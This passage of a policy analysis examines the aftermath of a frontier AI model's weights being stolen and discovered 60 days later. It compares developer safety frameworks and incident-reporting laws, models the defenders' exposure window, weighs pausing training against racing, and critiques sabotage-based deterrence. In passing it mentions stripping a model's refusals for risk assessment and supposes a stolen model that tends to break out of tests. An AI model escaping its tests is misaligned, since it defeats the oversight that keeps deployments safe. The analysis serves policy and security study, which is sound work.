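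Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework gives the company the most freedom. It recommends roughly SL4 security for such a model. A successful theft would suggest either that the company had not reached SL4 or that SL4 was not enough, but the framework would not require it to do anything differently in either case. The framework's most useful statement is that Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments when a model has reached a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A stolen copy held by a hostile state would fit that description well. But this is an aim with no deadline, and Google DeepMind decides whether the risk is unmitigated.

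| Plan | Promises that still mean something | What the developer could drop | What the plan lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards for other users; Risk Reports; external review of heavily redacted ones | The delay it owes while in the lead, if the thief is a rival developer | Theft as a trigger for an immediate risk analysis; a rule on how to count a stolen copy; a condition that the thief's route be closed before the next training run |
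| OpenAI | Safeguards for other users; the halt on Critical models, if OpenAI applies it again | Some safeguards, if another developer builds on or releases the stolen model | Theft as a change that requires a new assessment; a rule that failed security restarts the halt |
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards for other users; the aim of informing governments | Any of its recommendations | A deadline for informing governments; a duty to review the security level after a failure |

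All three changes in the first row are easy to write, and Anthropic could make them without knowing how a theft would happen. Only the condition on the next training run would be a major burden to keep.

### Who has to be told

Four texts set out reporting duties, and they differ on whether theft alone triggers them. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the law counts the exfiltration of weights as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. In this case the developer would not have to make such a report on day 60. It might never have to, because an injury that a state caused with a secret copy would be very hard to trace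 to the theft.

SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that kept describing its weights as secure after day 60 might break the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and this theft would probably have qualified. Later amendments brought the act's definitions close to California's, so a theft that causes no injury probably no longer qualifies. The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, much shorter than California's.

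The EU code of practice is the strictest of the texts in force. It lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to send a first report to the European Commission's AI Office. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. It is unclear when a company could call a theft resolved, since it can't get the copy back. The code is voluntary, and a model that a company keeps for internal use may fall outside it. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so a company that hasn't signed the code could argue that it need not report a theft that hasn't caused such harm.

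The framework that Anthropic proposed for governments in June 2026 lists unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The definition otherwise resembles California's. The 15 days would begin when the developer discovered the theft or facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

| Text | Does theft alone count? | Deadline | Recipient | Latest report in this case |
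|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, death or injury must follow | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority for imminent danger | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Probably none |
| EU code of practice | Yes | 5 days for the first report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Day 65 |
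| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | 15 days | A designated government agency | Day 75 |

Investors may learn of a theft before any safety agency does. Companies listed on US stock exchanges, such as Google's parent Alphabet, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security, which seems likely in a case of state espionage.

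Even under Anthropic's proposal, the agency could do little after learning of a theft. It would share the news with other federal agencies and the national laboratories, but it could fine developers or block releases only for particular violations, such as a missing report or a model that is too dangerous "as deployed". The developer has not deployed the thief's copy, so the theft would not give the agency any new power. Anthropic also wants channels for developers to tell each other about distillation attacks, but it proposes none for weight theft.

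### The sixty days before discovery

All these deadlines run from the day the developer learns of the theft. The choice between 3 days and 15 matters much less than the 60 days that have already passed by then. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese ones. Sixty days is a sixth to a third of that lead.

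The delay matters most for software repairs. Suppose the thief gets the model running on day r, the developer discovers the theft on day D, and defenders need F days after a warning to repair the most important flaws. They are exposed for

D + F − r days

If r is 30, D is 60 and F is 45, the defenders are exposed for 75 days. Finding the theft a month earlier would shorten this as much as finishing repairs a month sooner. If the defenders had had the model since day 0, they would be exposed for only 15 days, so one benefit of a restricted release to defenders is protection against a theft that nobody has noticed.

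Late discovery also casts doubt on decisions the developer made in the meantime. It may have published a risk report that called theft unlikely, or extended a pause because it believed it was ahead. Models it trained on the same systems after day 0 may also have been stolen. An intruder who could copy weights might have been able to alter them too, so staff would have to check later models for tampering before relying on them.

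If the developer deletes detailed logs after 30 days, by day 60 it has no record of the break-in and may not be able to tell whether the thief took the public version or a test version without refusals. The safer assumption is that the thief took the test version. The first warning could also come from an intelligence agency that wants to protect its source. The developer might then know about the theft but not be free to tell anyone, or even to ask its own staff the questions it needs to investigate.

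### What a developer can still do

The easiest response is to warn officials and other developers. A supplier's flaw or a recruiter's approach that worked at one company may work at the next, so the most useful thing to share is how the theft was done. A warning does nothing about the stolen copy, and it may tell the thief that the developer has noticed, so investigators may ask for silence while they watch the route the thief used. But silence leaves every other company with the same weakness exposed. Telling competitors' security teams privately seems a sensible compromise, as long as they can keep the secret.

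A warning is more useful to defenders who also have the model. *After Mythos*, a playbook for the US government from the think tank IAPS, argues that limited releases such as Project Glasswing give defenders an advantage only when government agencies share information well. It proposes a federal hub linking the intelligence agencies, the government's AI testing centre and the agencies that defend networks. After a theft, the hub could tell software maintainers which flaws to fix first without explaining why. Early access wouldn't help much against espionage that relies on bribery, or against a state that uses the stolen copy mainly for its own AI research.

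There is hardly anything to give defenders against automated research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that plans to make society more resilient to automated research and loss of control are less developed than those for biology and cyberattacks. Anthropic's June framework adds that the most important resilience measures, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, take years to build, so a government that started on them on day 60 would be too late for this model.

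The developer should also reassess the model as if its weights were public, by removing the refusals, training the model further on dangerous material and measuring the result, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. The test would show what the thief can now do, which is what officials most need to know. But treating the weights as public would exaggerate the danger from amateurs, who still have no copy. It would be better to write two assessments, one for the state that has the model and one in case that state loses control of it. The second would also help the developer decide in advance what to do if the weights appeared online.

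The developer might also reasonably relax restrictions for vetted defenders, because the attacker they face has no restrictions at all.

### Whether to stop training or hurry

If the route used in the theft is still open, the state that stole the weights may also get every improvement the developer makes to the model. Stopping further training can prevent this, though it doesn't recover what was stolen. The stop would last until staff had closed the route and checked their systems, so its length would depend on what they found.

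A company may accept a delay for this reason, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up highly restricted computing clusters, and begun to replace outside software with its own. According to Daily Sabah, it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's plan did not require the delay, and the company can end it when it likes.

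Other developers would respond by finishing the next model sooner. A state that stole the current model would have caught up, and only a better model would put the developer ahead again. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for staying ahead because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but Amodei also wants the industry to slow down enough to manage the risks. A theft would make it much harder to do both.

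Hurrying to the next model helps only if the thief can't take that one too. Suppose the next model would put the developer six months ahead, but there is a 50% chance that the same thief would copy it at once. The expected lead is three months. If the developer first spent six weeks on security, its lead would be at most four and a half months, so the delay would increase the expected lead if it brought the chance of a second theft below one in three. The harm the thief could do with the better model is a further reason to fix the security first.

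In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues instead for an early pause in AI research and an agreement with China to slow down. If China refuses, he would continue as slowly as possible without losing to it, while also trying to slow China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. A theft would remove most of the room for going slowly alone, which would strengthen his case for an agreement. It would probably also make the agreement harder to reach, because the two governments would be arguing over the theft.

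The two governments could at least talk through the incident hotline that the White House has set up with China, which Amodei's essay welcomes. The victim's government could use it to warn that the stolen model had a dangerous fault, such as a tendency to break out of tests, which the thief might otherwise discover too late. But that government would have to admit how much it knew about the theft, and the thief would have to believe the warning despite having good reason to suspect a trick.

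### Threatening sabotage

US law bars a private company from breaking into someone else's computers, even to delete its own stolen file, but a state may do it covertly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect a state that sees a rival bidding for sole control of very advanced AI to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The means range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

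The theory of deterrence by sabotage was not designed for theft, and sabotage works badly against a copied file. A trillion-weight model fits on one server, so a state can keep it anywhere and make as many backups as it likes. Sabotage has a better chance of stopping the thief from training a successor or running enough copies to replace a research institute, because either would take a large data centre with a heavy power supply, which is hard to hide. A credible threat of sabotage might therefore deter the thief from using the model to build a better one, though not from using it for espionage.

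Critics doubt the threat would be credible. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence work, because states can't see each other's progress clearly, have no agreed red lines, and can't be confident that an attack would do lasting damage. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND, also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme calls for an attack to prevent something that may not be imminent.

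The theft makes the visibility problem worse. The developer needed 60 days to notice what had happened on its own computers, and its government would have to find out much faster what a foreign service was doing in a secret laboratory. It is also hard to say when a state has crossed the line, because giving its scientists a stolen model speeds up their work gradually. Supporters of the theory can answer that a threat can deter without being certain, and that data centres are expensive, fragile and easy to find from the air. That argument is good for a huge training run but weak for the months when the thief is only running the model.

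If the thief were a nuclear power, sabotaging its data centres might also start a war that did far more damage than the stolen model. Weight security can also make the threat of sabotage less workable as a deterrent. States can deter each other this way only if each can see roughly what the other is building, and the isolation that keeps spies away from the weights makes it harder for them to see that nothing alarming is going on.
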